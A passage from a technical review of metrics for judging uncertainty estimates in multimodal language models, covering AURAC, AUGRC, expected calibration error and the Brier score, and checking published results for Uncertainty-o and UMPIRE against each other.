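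*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for large datasets, an error's weight in the area under the curve is −ln *s*, where *s* is the share of all answers that are at least as certain as the error. The weights average 1 over the whole ranking. Counting from the most certain answer, an error at the 1% mark has a weight of 4.6, compared with 0.69 at the 50% mark and 0.11 at the 90% mark.

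### Is that weight too high?

Traub and colleagues accept that the error rate among kept answers is the right measure once someone has chosen a threshold, because it gives the risk for a patient whose result the system has accepted. They object to averaging it over all thresholds, because at low coverage the rate is calculated from very few answers, and one error among the most confident ones can dominate the average.

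They propose dividing by the number of all questions instead, including the refused ones. If a system keeps three of the ten answers and one of them is wrong, the ordinary risk is 1/3 and this "generalised risk" is 1/10. The area under the new curve is AUGRC, and lower is better. It depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

This is the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, the first is wrong and ranks as more certain than the second. For the ten answers it is 0.208 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.13. Either of the two moves above would raise it to 0.15, because the weight of an error now falls by the same amount with each place down the ranking.

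Traub and colleagues also require that a metric never get worse when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. AURAC fails this requirement. Suppose model A answers six of ten questions correctly, but its most certain answer is wrong, as in the first of the two moves. Model B answers five correctly. From most to least certain, its answers are three right, five wrong and two right.

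| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AURAC (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.660 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.225 |

Model B has the higher AURAC even though model A is more accurate and has the better AUROC. Choosing B is sensible for someone who will use three answers or fewer. The models tie at four answers, and A is better at five or more.

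The problem also occurs in real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, Traub and colleagues compared two classifiers with different uncertainty scores. One had higher accuracy and AUROC, but the other had the better AURC. The main cause was a few confident errors. The more accurate classifier made 446 errors, and four of them, all within the most certain 27% of its predictions, produced the first four peaks in its risk curve. Across six image datasets and 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

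The photos behind those confident errors turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This is a serious concern for multimodal benchmarks because a wrong reference answer can get a correct, confident answer marked wrong, and AURAC weights confident errors most. Among 1,000 answers, wrongly marking the most certain one as an error lowers AURAC by 0.0075, about eleven times as much as the same mistake in the middle of the certainty ranking. Anyone reporting AURAC should therefore check by hand the answers marked wrong among the most certain few percent.

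The experiment by Ding and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute, because AUGRC passes their test too. Calculated from its formula, AUGRC rises from 0.0039 to 0.0043 for the worse classifier. They argue that the metric should include accuracy, and both metrics do.

AUGRC, however, adds no information to a table that already lists accuracy and AUROC. Normalising it in the same way as AURAC gives 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten answers this is 0.58, and any other arrangement of the correct and wrong answers with the same AUROC would give the same value. AURAC also depends on whether the errors come near the top.

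The work by Estienne and colleagues suggests a way to decide between the two weights, although they reject AURC for a different reason, which is that it ignores whether an uncertainty score works as a probability. Their own metric, ECUAS, gives a penalty of 1 for accepting a wrong answer and a penalty between 0 and 1 for refusing. The system refuses whenever its estimated probability of error, *u*, is higher than the penalty for refusing. ECUAS averages the total penalty over all possible refusal penalties, with a setting *n* that determines which of them count most.

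For open-ended questions, a wrong answer costs this much more than a right one with the same *u*:

- −ln *u* when *n* = 0, which gives the most weight to cases where refusing is cheap compared with an error
- 2(1 − *u*) when *n* = 1, which gives equal weight to every refusal cost

These have the same shapes as the weights in AURAC and AUGRC, except that they use a probability instead of a position in the ranking. Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. By analogy, AURAC's heavy weight on confident errors suits a medical system that can pass doubtful scans to a radiologist, and AUGRC suits a general comparison of methods when nobody knows yet how serious the consequences of a refusal will be. The analogy is loose, since a position in a ranking isn't a probability of error, but it suggests that neither weight is right for every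 use.

### Ties, grids and small samples

Two programs can compute different AURACs from the same scores, for example because they handle ties differently. In the standard formula, given by Zhou and colleagues, each answer's score is used once as the threshold, and the system keeps every answer that is at least as certain. Tied answers are therefore added together, and each is assigned the accuracy measured after the whole group has been added. A constant score then has an AURAC of exactly *a*, the accuracy over all answers, as it should.

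The quicker method is to sort the answers once and keep a running count of errors. Unless the program handles ties separately, it adds tied answers one at a time in whatever order the sort leaves them. This matters for semantic entropy, which gives many questions a score of exactly 0. Suppose 40% of the questions score 0 and 85% of those answers are right. AURAC would be 0.06 too high if the right answers came first within the group, and 0.11 too low if the wrong ones came first. Results files are rarely sorted by correctness, but they often list questions by type, and some types are harder than others.

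AURAC also depends on which coverage values are used. Farquhar and colleagues define it over "all cut-off percentages", which doesn't specify the spacing or the starting point. For the ten answers, using only 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% gives 0.787 instead of 0.778.

Mistakes in the scaling can be larger. Suppose a program measures accuracy at 20 evenly spaced coverage values from 10% to 100%, multiplies each accuracy by the spacing of 0.047 and adds up the results. A model that gets everything right would score 0.947 instead of 1, because the grid doesn't cover the first tenth of the curve. Taking the plain average of the 20 accuracies avoids this. It is safest to use one coverage value per answer, as in the table of ten, and to publish the code.

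The left end of the curve is very noisy because it depends on few answers. The first point is the accuracy of a single answer, so it can only be 0 or 1. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions per dataset, so 1% coverage is four answers and 50% coverage is 200. If the true accuracy is 90% at both points, the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.02. If the most certain of the 400 answers is wrong instead of right, AURAC falls by 0.016, while the two best methods on VQAv2 in the tests by Lau and colleagues were only 0.002 apart.

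Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate of AURC is slightly biased in small samples, though the bias shrinks as the dataset grows. The paired bootstrap works for AURAC as it does for AUROC, and shows whether one detector's lead over another depends on a few confident errors. The curve can also start at a minimum coverage, such as 10%, if no one would use a system that answers less than that. The random and perfect values used for normalising should then be computed over the same range.

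A score with a higher AURAC can also be worse at the coverage someone plans to use. Farquhar and colleagues tested 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy had a much higher AURAC than P(true) and gave more accurate answers when the system refused less than 20% of the claims. Once the system refused 20%, P(true) was slightly more accurate.

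## Checking the score as a probability with expected calibration error

AUROC and AURAC depend only on how the score ranks the answers. A ranking is enough to decide which answers to check first, but some decisions need a probability. Suppose an expert's check costs $1 and always finds an error, while an error that gets through costs $5. Checking is worth the money only for answers with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and a ranking doesn't show which answers those are.

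### Predicted and observed error rates

An uncertainty score is calibrated if it equals the probability of error. Among all answers with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% should be wrong. If *u* is the score, the condition is:

P(wrong | *u* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Many papers compare confidence with accuracy instead. If confidence is 1 − *u*, this gives the same gaps, because accuracy is one minus the error rate.

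Few answers in a test set have the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. In each bin, they compare the mean score, which is the predicted error rate, with the share of answers that are wrong. A reliability diagram plots the predicted rate on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the model made more errors than predicted, so it was overconfident.

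The table does this for the ten answers from the AUROC example, reading each score as a probability of error.

| Scores | Answers | Mean score | Error rate | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.025 |

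Expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, which is 0.22. If bin *b* holds *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *N* answers, the formula is:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |error rate<sub>b</sub> − mean score<sub>b</sub>|

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, credit expected calibration error to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues.

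### The effect of the bins

ECE depends heavily on the number of bins. The ten answers have an ECE of 0.04 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.32 with ten bins.

Wide bins let opposite mistakes cancel. Six answers score below 0.5, with a mean of 0.225, and one of them is wrong, which is close to what the scores predict. But the wrong answer scored only 0.15, which can't be seen from the average. In a narrow bin, an answer may be alone, and the bin's error rate is then either 0 or 1. A correct answer with a score of 0.3 then adds a gap of 0.3, even if 0.3 was the right probability of error.

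The position of the bin edges also affects the ECE. The table puts the score of 0.80 in the top bin. A program that puts it in the bin below would report an ECE of 0.18 instead of 0.22.

Equal-width binning can also leave some bins nearly empty. In the table, the single answer at 0.65 contributes almost a third of the ECE. Equal-size bins avoid this by holding the same number of answers each. With five bins of two answers each, the ECE is 0.20. But when scores are unevenly spread, an equal-size bin can cover a wide range, and its average may hide large gaps between score and accuracy. Ties are a problem here, as they are for AURAC, because the sorting order decides which bin each tied answer goes in.

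Small samples make ECE too high on average, because chance differences between the predicted and observed rates count as errors in whichever direction they go. If a bin has *n* answers and a true error rate of *p*, the observed rate differs from *p* by about 0.8√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on average. For a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly from 0 to 1, this gives:

expected ECE ≈ 0.31 × √(number of bins / number of answers)

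With ten bins, that is 0.03 for 1,000 answers and 0.13 for 60.

This can account for much of a published ECE. Lau and colleagues report an ECE of 0.072 for UMPIRE on VQA-RAD, a set of 450 questions about radiology images, using 15 bins. If the scores are evenly spread, as assumed before, perfect calibration would still give an ECE of about 0.06.

A simulation can measure the effect for any set of scores by treating each score as the true probability of error, then repeatedly drawing random outcomes and computing the ECE. For the ten answers, perfect calibration would give an average ECE of 0.24 with five bins and 0.14 with two. The measured values of 0.22 and 0.04 are lower, so they are not evidence of miscalibration, but ten answers are too few to tell whether the scores are calibrated.

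The number of bins matters less when methods are compared on the same large dataset. Lau and colleagues varied the number of bins on 3,000 questions from AdVQA, a set of adversarial questions about images, and UMPIRE had the lowest ECE for every number they tried.

### What ECE does not reward

Suppose a detector predicts a 40% chance of error for each of the ten answers. Four of the ten are wrong, so the prediction matches the error rate and the ECE is 0. But the detector gives right and wrong answers the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Lau and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they require a score to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as be calibrated.

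The Brier score penalises this kind of prediction. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 in a weather journal. If *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*u*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)²

A lower Brier score is better. The original ten scores give 0.179, while predicting 0.4 every time gives 0.24. The Brier score also needs no bins.

It combines two qualities. For a score that takes only a few values, put the answers with the same value in one group. The Brier score then equals:

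*e*(1 − *e*) + average (predicted rate − observed rate)² − average (observed rate − *e*)²

Here *e* is the error rate over all answers, and both averages weight each group by its size. The second term measures miscalibration. The third improves the total when the score separates groups with different error rates.

The table compares three ways of predicting the error rates in the earlier example, which had 10 errors on 100 easy questions and 60 on 100 hard ones.

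| Predicted for easy | Predicted for hard | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.228 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.170 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.165 |

The constant prediction has a better ECE than the second prediction, although only the second shows which questions are hard. The second has a much better Brier score than the constant prediction, and its score is nearly as good as the third's.

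The constant has an ECE of 0 only because the two sets are pooled. On each set alone, its ECE is 0.25, because it predicts too many errors on the easy questions and too few on the hard ones.

The Brier score has a practical meaning too. Recall the penalties that Estienne and colleagues use: 1 for accepting a wrong answer, and between 0 and 1 for refusing. Averaged evenly over all refusal costs, refusals cost *u*²/2 per question, and each wrong answer costs a further 1 − *u* from the cases in which the system accepts it. Adding these up gives:

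average cost = ½ × (Brier score + error rate)

For the ten answers, this is 0.29, compared with 0.32 for the constant and 0.20 for a perfect detector. ECE has no such link to the losses from decisions.

Like AURAC, the Brier score depends on how accurate the model is. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, a constant prediction of 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.048, far better than the 0.179 above. It is fairer to compare a detector with a constant prediction of the error rate on the same answers. The Brier score of the ten scores above is 25% lower than that of this constant prediction.

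### Turning an entropy into a probability

P(true) and stated confidence are already on a scale from 0 to 1, but researchers have to convert an entropy to that scale before they can measure its calibration. The ECE then depends on the conversion as well as on the score. Three recent papers each use a different conversion.

**Division by the maximum.** For Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues divide the entropy by the highest value possible for the number of samples. This requires no other data, but there is no reason to expect the result to equal the error rate. For example, a model that guesses at random between two options is wrong half the time. Five samples can form at most two clusters, so the converted score can't exceed 0.42 and averages 0.36. Lau and colleagues make the related objection that it is unclear how to compare an entropy over two possible answers with one over five.

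Lau and colleagues use min-max scaling. They find the lowest and highest scores in an unlabeled 5% sample of the dataset, then rescale every score so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works if the error rate rises linearly with the score and the sample includes both questions that the model almost always gets right and questions that it almost always gets wrong.

They check the first condition with the correlation between the scores and the error rates across bins. This correlation can be perfect even when the probabilities are badly off. If the true error rate rises steadily from 5% to 40%, min-max scaling still stretches the predictions from 0 to 100%, so the ECE would be about 0.28 for evenly spread scores. One extreme score in the sample can also shift all the other scaled scores.

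Seifi and colleagues use a sample of labelled answers to convert scores into probabilities of error. They sort the sample's scores into eight equal-size bins and replace each score with the error rate in its bin. Isotonic regression then averages neighbouring bins whose error rates are in the wrong order, so that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

For example, splitting the ten answers into five pairs gives error rates of 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from the lowest scores to the highest. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 0.25. The new predictions have an ECE of 0 on these ten answers, but only because the same answers determined them, so a fair test needs new answers.

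To see how much the conversion matters, suppose a model answers 100 questions and a detector takes five samples for each. All five samples agree on 50 questions, and 10% of those answers are wrong. The samples split four to one on 30 questions, where 40% of the answers are wrong, and three to two on the other 20, where 60% are wrong.

| Conversion | Predicted error rates | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
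| Divide by the maximum | 0, 0.31, 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Min-max scaling | 0, 0.74, 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Map fitted on labels | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Constant | 0.29 for all | 0 | 0.21 |

The first three rows use the same entropies and all have an AUROC of 0.76, but min-max scaling makes the Brier score worse than that of the constant. An ECE of 0.11 in one paper and 0.23 in another could therefore come from equally informative scores.

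The papers also bin the scores differently. Seifi and colleagues use ten equal-width bins. Lau and colleagues use 15 equal-size bins and represent each by its highest score instead of its mean, which alone makes the prediction about 0.03 too high if the scores are evenly spread. ECEs from these papers can't be compared with each other, and even within a paper, an ECE is a fair test of a score only when the score is used with that particular conversion.

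### UMPIRE and Uncertainty-o

Across eight sets of questions about images, sound and video, UMPIRE had an average ECE of 0.062, compared with 0.211 for semantic entropy. UMPIRE had the lowest ECE on five of the eight sets. On the video questions, an entropy based on token probabilities did better than UMPIRE, with an ECE of 0.082 compared with 0.126.

That simpler entropy had an average calibration error of 0.080 over all eight datasets, so it was also much better calibrated than semantic entropy. But it was worse at ranking the answers, with an average AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Min-max scaling happens to suit the simpler entropy better. Semantic entropy's calibration error varied from 0.045 on VQAv2 to 0.376 on VQA-RAD, so the same conversion can work well on one dataset and fail on another.

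A small amount of labelled data can improve UMPIRE's calibration. When Lau and colleagues used labels for 10% of the data to choose the weight between UMPIRE's two terms, the average ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.048, while the AUROC stayed at 0.81.

In the Uncertainty-o experiments, good ranking and good calibration often did not occur together. On ClothoV2, a set of sound recordings, Uncertainty-o had an AUROC of 0.777 and an ECE of 0.213. For GPT-4o on MM-Vet, its ECE was much lower, at 0.086, but its AUROC was only 0.561. Zhang and colleagues present reliability diagrams for ClothoV2 as evidence that their score follows the error rate more closely than semantic entropy does. Compared with semantic entropy, Uncertainty-o raised the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.777 but lowered the ECE only from 0.237 to 0.213.

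One of their ECE figures is also hard to reconcile with the method they describe. On a set of video questions, they report an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.506 when using two perturbed prompts. Two answers can only agree or disagree, so the converted score must be 0 or 1. They report elsewhere that the model answers 62.9% of these questions correctly, and with an AUROC so close to chance, the ECE should be at least 0.37. They probably calculated either the score or the ECE in some other way, so these figures are better used for comparing methods within the paper than as probabilities of error.

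### A fitted map compared with a constant

Seifi and colleagues pooled up to 60 labelled questions from each benchmark and fitted one map for each combination of model and method. For comparison, they included a constant prediction equal to the error rate in the pooled sample. They then measured ECE and the Brier score on each benchmark and averaged the results.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
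|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.215 | 0.60 |
| P(true) | 0.131 | 0.213 | 0.71 |
| Maximum token entropy, separate run | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.118 | 0.204 | 0.71 |
| KLE, ten samples | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.74 |
| Constant | 0.110 | 0.233 | 0.50 |

None of the methods has a clearly better ECE than the constant. On long answers, the constant had the lowest ECE, at 0.060, but the worst Brier score. KLE ranks first and the constant last by both AUROC and the Brier scores in the table. KLE's Brier score was about 18% lower than the constant's, so KLE gives useful information about which answers are wrong but leaves most of the uncertainty.

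The constant prediction has an ECE above 0 because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. On average, the models got about 39% of the questions wrong, but the error rate was 15% on ScienceQA and 54% on MMMU. Predicting 39% everywhere is off by 0.24 on ScienceQA and 0.15 on MMMU. The average gap across all six sets of questions is about 0.105, close to the reported 0.110.

Much of the other methods' calibration error probably has the same cause, because a single map gives a score the same probability on every benchmark. An entropy of 0.5 may mean a 20% chance of error on school science questions and a 50% chance on university ones. The result therefore shows that a map fitted on a mixture of questions works poorly on each kind separately, not that these scores can't be calibrated. A hospital that wants probabilities should fit the map on questions like the ones its staff ask.

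The test was also slightly too easy because Seifi and colleagues evaluated the maps on the full benchmarks, including the questions used for fitting. In LLaVA-Bench, all 60 questions were used for both fitting and evaluation.

### Overconfidence in stated answers

Stated confidence and P(true) can be tested without a fitted map. In the same experiments, ECE without the map was 0.29 for stated confidence and 0.25 for P(true), about twice as high as after fitting.

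Most of the calibration error in stated confidence comes from the roughly 73% of replies given with maximum confidence, which implies no chance of being wrong. If these replies were wrong at the average rate of 39%, they alone would add 0.28 to the ECE.

Among the InternVL2 models, the share of maximum-confidence replies rose from 73% at 2 billion parameters to 89% at 26 billion. A fitted map corrects the average by replacing "certain" with the actual error rate of those answers, but they all still have the same score. This is why, after fitting, stated confidence has a lower ECE than P(true) in the table despite a much lower AUROC.

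Seifi and colleagues cite four earlier studies as evidence that multimodal models are overconfident and poorly calibrated when they state their confidence as a number. One is *Overconfidence is key*, a 2024 paper by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, and the other three are from 2025, including one by Xuan and colleagues.

### Training a model to be better calibrated

A fitted map changes the score and leaves the model alone. Krishnan and colleagues change the model instead. They fine-tune it with a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that penalises low entropy on wrong tokens and high entropy on right ones. For a wrong token with probability *p* and entropy *H*, the penalty is:

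−*p* log(tanh *H*)

The tanh function maps the entropy to a value between 0 and 1. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01, the penalty is 2.9. If it instead gives the wrong token 0.4 and three alternatives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.06. The model therefore learns to be less certain when it is wrong.

They tested this on text models using CoQA, a set of questions whose answers are in a passage, and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The table gives the ECE for Llama-2-13B.

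| Version of the model | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.056 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.032 | 0.224 |
| Fine-tuning with the new loss | 0.008 | 0.137 |

The new loss gave the lowest ECE on both sets and slightly higher accuracy. But the ECE on TriviaQA remained large, and for the smaller Llama-2-7B it only fell from 0.230 to 0.209. This may be because the loss scores tokens one at a time. A token counts as wrong if it differs from the reference, even when the model has begun a correct answer in other words.

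Krishnan and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, and described this as a calibration check. It needs no bins or right-or-wrong labels. But like AUROC, a rank correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't test whether the uncertainty score is accurate as a probability. This correlation also has the same problem with answer length as ROUGE-L.

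The paper's one multimodal test, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured only how well the scores ranked the answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.54 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.66 with the new loss. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration, so the large reductions in ECE were shown only for the text models.

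## What the published comparisons found

Converting a score into a probability corrects its scale but cannot improve how it ranks the answers, so a user has to choose a score that already ranks them well. Three studies measured how well the available methods rank the answers of multimodal models. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, Uncertainty-o, in June 2025, and Lau and colleagues tested theirs, UMPIRE, in February 2026. Seifi and colleagues compared existing methods on open models in September 2026.

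| | Uncertainty-o | UMPIRE | Open-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Images, video, sound, point clouds | Images, video, sound | Images |
| Models | 10, including GPT-4o | 3 in the main results | 12, with 2 to 72 billion parameters |
| Samples per question | 5 | 50 | 5 or 10 |
| Labels | Comparison with the reference | Exact match with the reference | GPT-4o as judge |
| Ranking metrics | AUROC, AURAC | AUROC, AURAC | AUROC |

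Semantic entropy, which all three studies tested, had an average AUROC of 0.77 in the UMPIRE experiments, 0.71 in the open-model comparison and 0.56 on the twelve main sets of the Uncertainty-o experiments. Because the same method's AUROC varies this much between studies, one method's AUROC in one paper can't be compared with another method's AUROC in a different paper.

### Uncertainty-o across five kinds of data

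Zhang and colleagues compared Uncertainty-o with semantic entropy ("SE" in the table), the model's stated confidence, and GAVIE, in which a second model scores the answer. They used InternVL for questions about images, VideoLLaMA for video, OneLLM for sound and PointLLM for point clouds. They also used GPT-4o for images, and four models that generate images, video, sound or point clouds.

| Test set | AUROC, SE | AUROC, Uncertainty-o | AURAC, SE | AURAC, Uncertainty-o |
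|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (image) | 0.658 | 0.680 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| MM-Vet (image) | 0.606 | 0.635 | 0.569 | 0.664 |
| COCO captions (image) | 0.601 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| MSRVTTQA (video) | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.351 | 0.392 |
| MSVDQA (video) | 0.471 | 0.524 | 0.327 | 0.363 |
| NextQA (video) | 0.591 | 0.674 | 0.624 | 0.690 |
| ClothoV2 (sound) | 0.621 | 0.777 | 0.385 | 0.441 |
| ClothoAQA (sound) | 0.567 | 0.681 | 0.502 | 0.510 |
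| AudioCaps (sound) | 0.509 | 0.567 | 0.424 | 0.466 |
| ModelNet (point cloud) | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.921 |
| ShapeNet (point cloud) | 0.546 | 0.606 | 0.736 | 0.780 |
| Objaverse (point cloud) | 0.501 | 0.569 | 0.385 | 0.438 |
| MM-Vet, GPT-4o | 0.528 | 0.561 | 0.649 | 0.758 |
| Image generation | 0.508 | 0.595 | 0.701 | 0.745 |
| Video generation | 0.547 | 0.611 | 0.309 | 0.389 |
| Sound generation | 0.481 | 0.535 | 0.728 | 0.814 |
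| Point cloud generation | 0.436 | 0.511 | 0.388 | 0.442 |

Uncertainty-o beats semantic entropy in every row, but many of its scores are low. Its average AUROC over the first twelve sets is 0.63. It is only slightly better than chance on MSVDQA, sound generation and point cloud generation. On chest X-rays, which Zhang and colleagues included as a safety-critical test, Uncertainty-o scored 0.590 and semantic entropy scored 0.524.

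A separate experiment tested the method on three of these sets with parts of it switched off. Without any perturbation, the results are identical to those listed for semantic entropy, so the method's lead in the table comes from perturbation. On MSRVTTQA, rewording the question raised the AUROC from 0.516 to 0.530, altering the video raised it to 0.541, and doing both raised it to 0.554. Grouping the answers by wording instead of meaning lowered it to 0.480.

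The gain, averaged over three sets for each kind of input, is 0.035 for images, 0.058 for video, 0.089 for point clouds and 0.109 for sound.

The generation results are harder to interpret because no simple rule determines when a generated picture or 3D shape is wrong. Zhang and colleagues write only that they compared the output with the ground truth. Lau and colleagues gave each generated image a graded score for how well it matches its caption, rather than labelling it right or wrong. They report a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 between UMPIRE's uncertainty and poor matches, depending on the model.

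### How to check a results table

The Uncertainty-o tables are a good exercise in checking published results, because a reader can test several of the numbers against each other.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a 23.2-point gain in AUROC for point cloud generation, where Uncertainty-o scored 0.511 and GAVIE scored 0.279. This large lead is not evidence that Uncertainty-o is a good detector, because its own score is close to chance (0.5) and GAVIE's is far below it. Reversing GAVIE's score would give 0.721, much better than Uncertainty-o, though nobody could know to reverse it without labelled data. Uncertainty-o's lead over semantic entropy is 7.5 points.

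The AURAC reported for VideoLLaMA on MSRVTTQA is 0.392, which is lower than the model's accuracy would suggest. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to revise the half of their answers with the highest uncertainty. Before any revision, VideoLLaMA answered 62.9% of the MSRVTTQA questions correctly. Rejecting answers in random order would therefore give an AURAC of about 0.629, and an uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.554 should normally do slightly better.

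An unusual order of answers can bring AURAC below the base accuracy even when AUROC is above 0.5. The lowest possible AURAC for a given AUROC can be found by rearranging the ranking, here with 1,000 answers, 371 of them wrong. Moving an error towards the certain end lowers AURAC, and each further step lowers it by more than the last. If two errors move apart, each passing one right answer, AURAC therefore falls while AUROC stays the same. Repeating this until no more moves are possible puts every error at one end of the ranking or the other.

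Errors at the uncertain end rank as more uncertain than all the right answers, and errors at the certain end rank as more uncertain than none of them, so an AUROC of 0.554 requires 55.4% of the errors, or about 206, to be at the uncertain end. The other 165 are at the certain end. If answers are kept in order from most to least certain, accuracy is 0 for the first 165, rises to 79% once all 629 right answers are included, and falls to 62.9% when the remaining errors are added.

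If *a* is the base accuracy and *x* is the share of all answers that are errors at the certain end, the area under this curve is:

lowest AURAC = *a* − *x* ln((*a* + *x*)/*x*) − *a* ln(*a* + *x*)

*x* = (1 − AUROC)(1 − *a*)

For MSRVTTQA, *x* is 0.165 and the lowest possible AURAC is 0.629 − 0.260 + 0.145 = 0.514. If all the errors at the uncertain end are tied, that minimum drops only to 0.50, so no order of these answers can give 0.392.

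The revision experiment covered four sets, and all four fail the check.

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | Lowest possible AURAC | Reported AURAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRVTTQA | 62.9% | 0.554 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| MSVDQA | 70.5% | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.363 |
| ClothoAQA | 57.1% | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.510 |
| ClothoV2 | 45.5% | 0.777 | 0.516 | 0.441 |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the gap. They may have used different subsets of the questions in the two experiments, labelled the answers by different rules, or computed AURAC in a non-standard way. Whatever the cause, a reader can't take 0.392 as the average accuracy VideoLLaMA would reach by refusing some questions from a set it answers with 62.9% accuracy.

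A rough formula helps when a paper doesn't report accuracy. If the error rate rises in a straight line from the most certain answer to the least certain one, then:

AURAC ≈ *a* + 3*a*(1 − *a*)(AUROC − 0.5)

For MSRVTTQA, this gives 0.392 when the accuracy is about 36%, so the AURAC and AUROC would fit a model that is usually wrong.

The formula also fits the UMPIRE results on OKVQA, a set of image questions that need outside knowledge. With accuracy set to 66%, it gives UMPIRE's reported AURAC of 0.83 from its AUROC of 0.753. At the same accuracy, it predicts an AURAC of 0.81 for semantic entropy (reported as 0.80) and 0.69 for Khan and Fu's consistency method (reported as 0.71).

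By the same formula, when one score replaces another on the same answers, a gain in AUROC should raise AURAC by at most three-quarters as much, because *a*(1 − *a*) is at most 0.25. On MM-Vet with InternVL, Uncertainty-o's AUROC is 0.029 higher than that of semantic entropy, so its AURAC should be at most about 0.02 higher. The reported difference is 0.095. The errors could have moved mainly away from the most certain answers, which would make such a large difference possible, but it is another reason to rely more on this paper's AUROCs than on its AURACs.

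### UMPIRE on short answers

Lau and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-13B for images, Phi-4-multimodal for sound and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B for video. They asked the models to answer in a word or phrase and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The image sets have between 450 and 15,000 questions, so most of the results are more precise than those from MM-Vet or LLaVA-Bench.

| Test set | AUROC, SE | AUROC, EigenScore | AUROC, UMPIRE | AURAC, SE | AURAC, UMPIRE |
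|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (image) | 0.847 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| OKVQA (image) | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| AdVQA (image) | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
| MathVista (image) | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.385 | 0.398 |
| VQA-RAD (image) | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.547 | 0.602 |
| SLUE (sound) | 0.800 | 0.788 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 0.878 |
| Spoken SQuAD (sound) | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
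| Video-MME (video) | 0.719 | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.700 |

UMPIRE's lead is modest but consistent. In a further test, Lau and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy, EigenScore and length-normalised entropy, using three models on each of three image sets. They report a *p*-value of 0.00195 for AUROC against each method. That is 1/512, the smallest value their rank test can give with nine pairs, so UMPIRE must have had the higher AUROC in all nine pairs each time. The nine pairs are not independent, because the three models answered the same questions.

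With five samples, UMPIRE's AUROC was 0.873 on VQAv2, 0.774 on AdVQA and 0.740 on OKVQA, each higher than semantic entropy's with 50 samples. On MathVista, however, UMPIRE scored 0.791 with five samples, below semantic entropy's 0.810.

The exact-match labels may have helped UMPIRE on some sets. Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference. A model that could word its answer in several ways is more likely to miss the reference wording, and it also spreads its probability over those wordings. That spread raises UMPIRE's probability term, while semantic entropy is designed to ignore it. The effect could be largest on Video-MME, where Lau and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones and required the text of the correct option. Video-MME has both the lowest AURAC and the largest gap between UMPIRE and semantic entropy.

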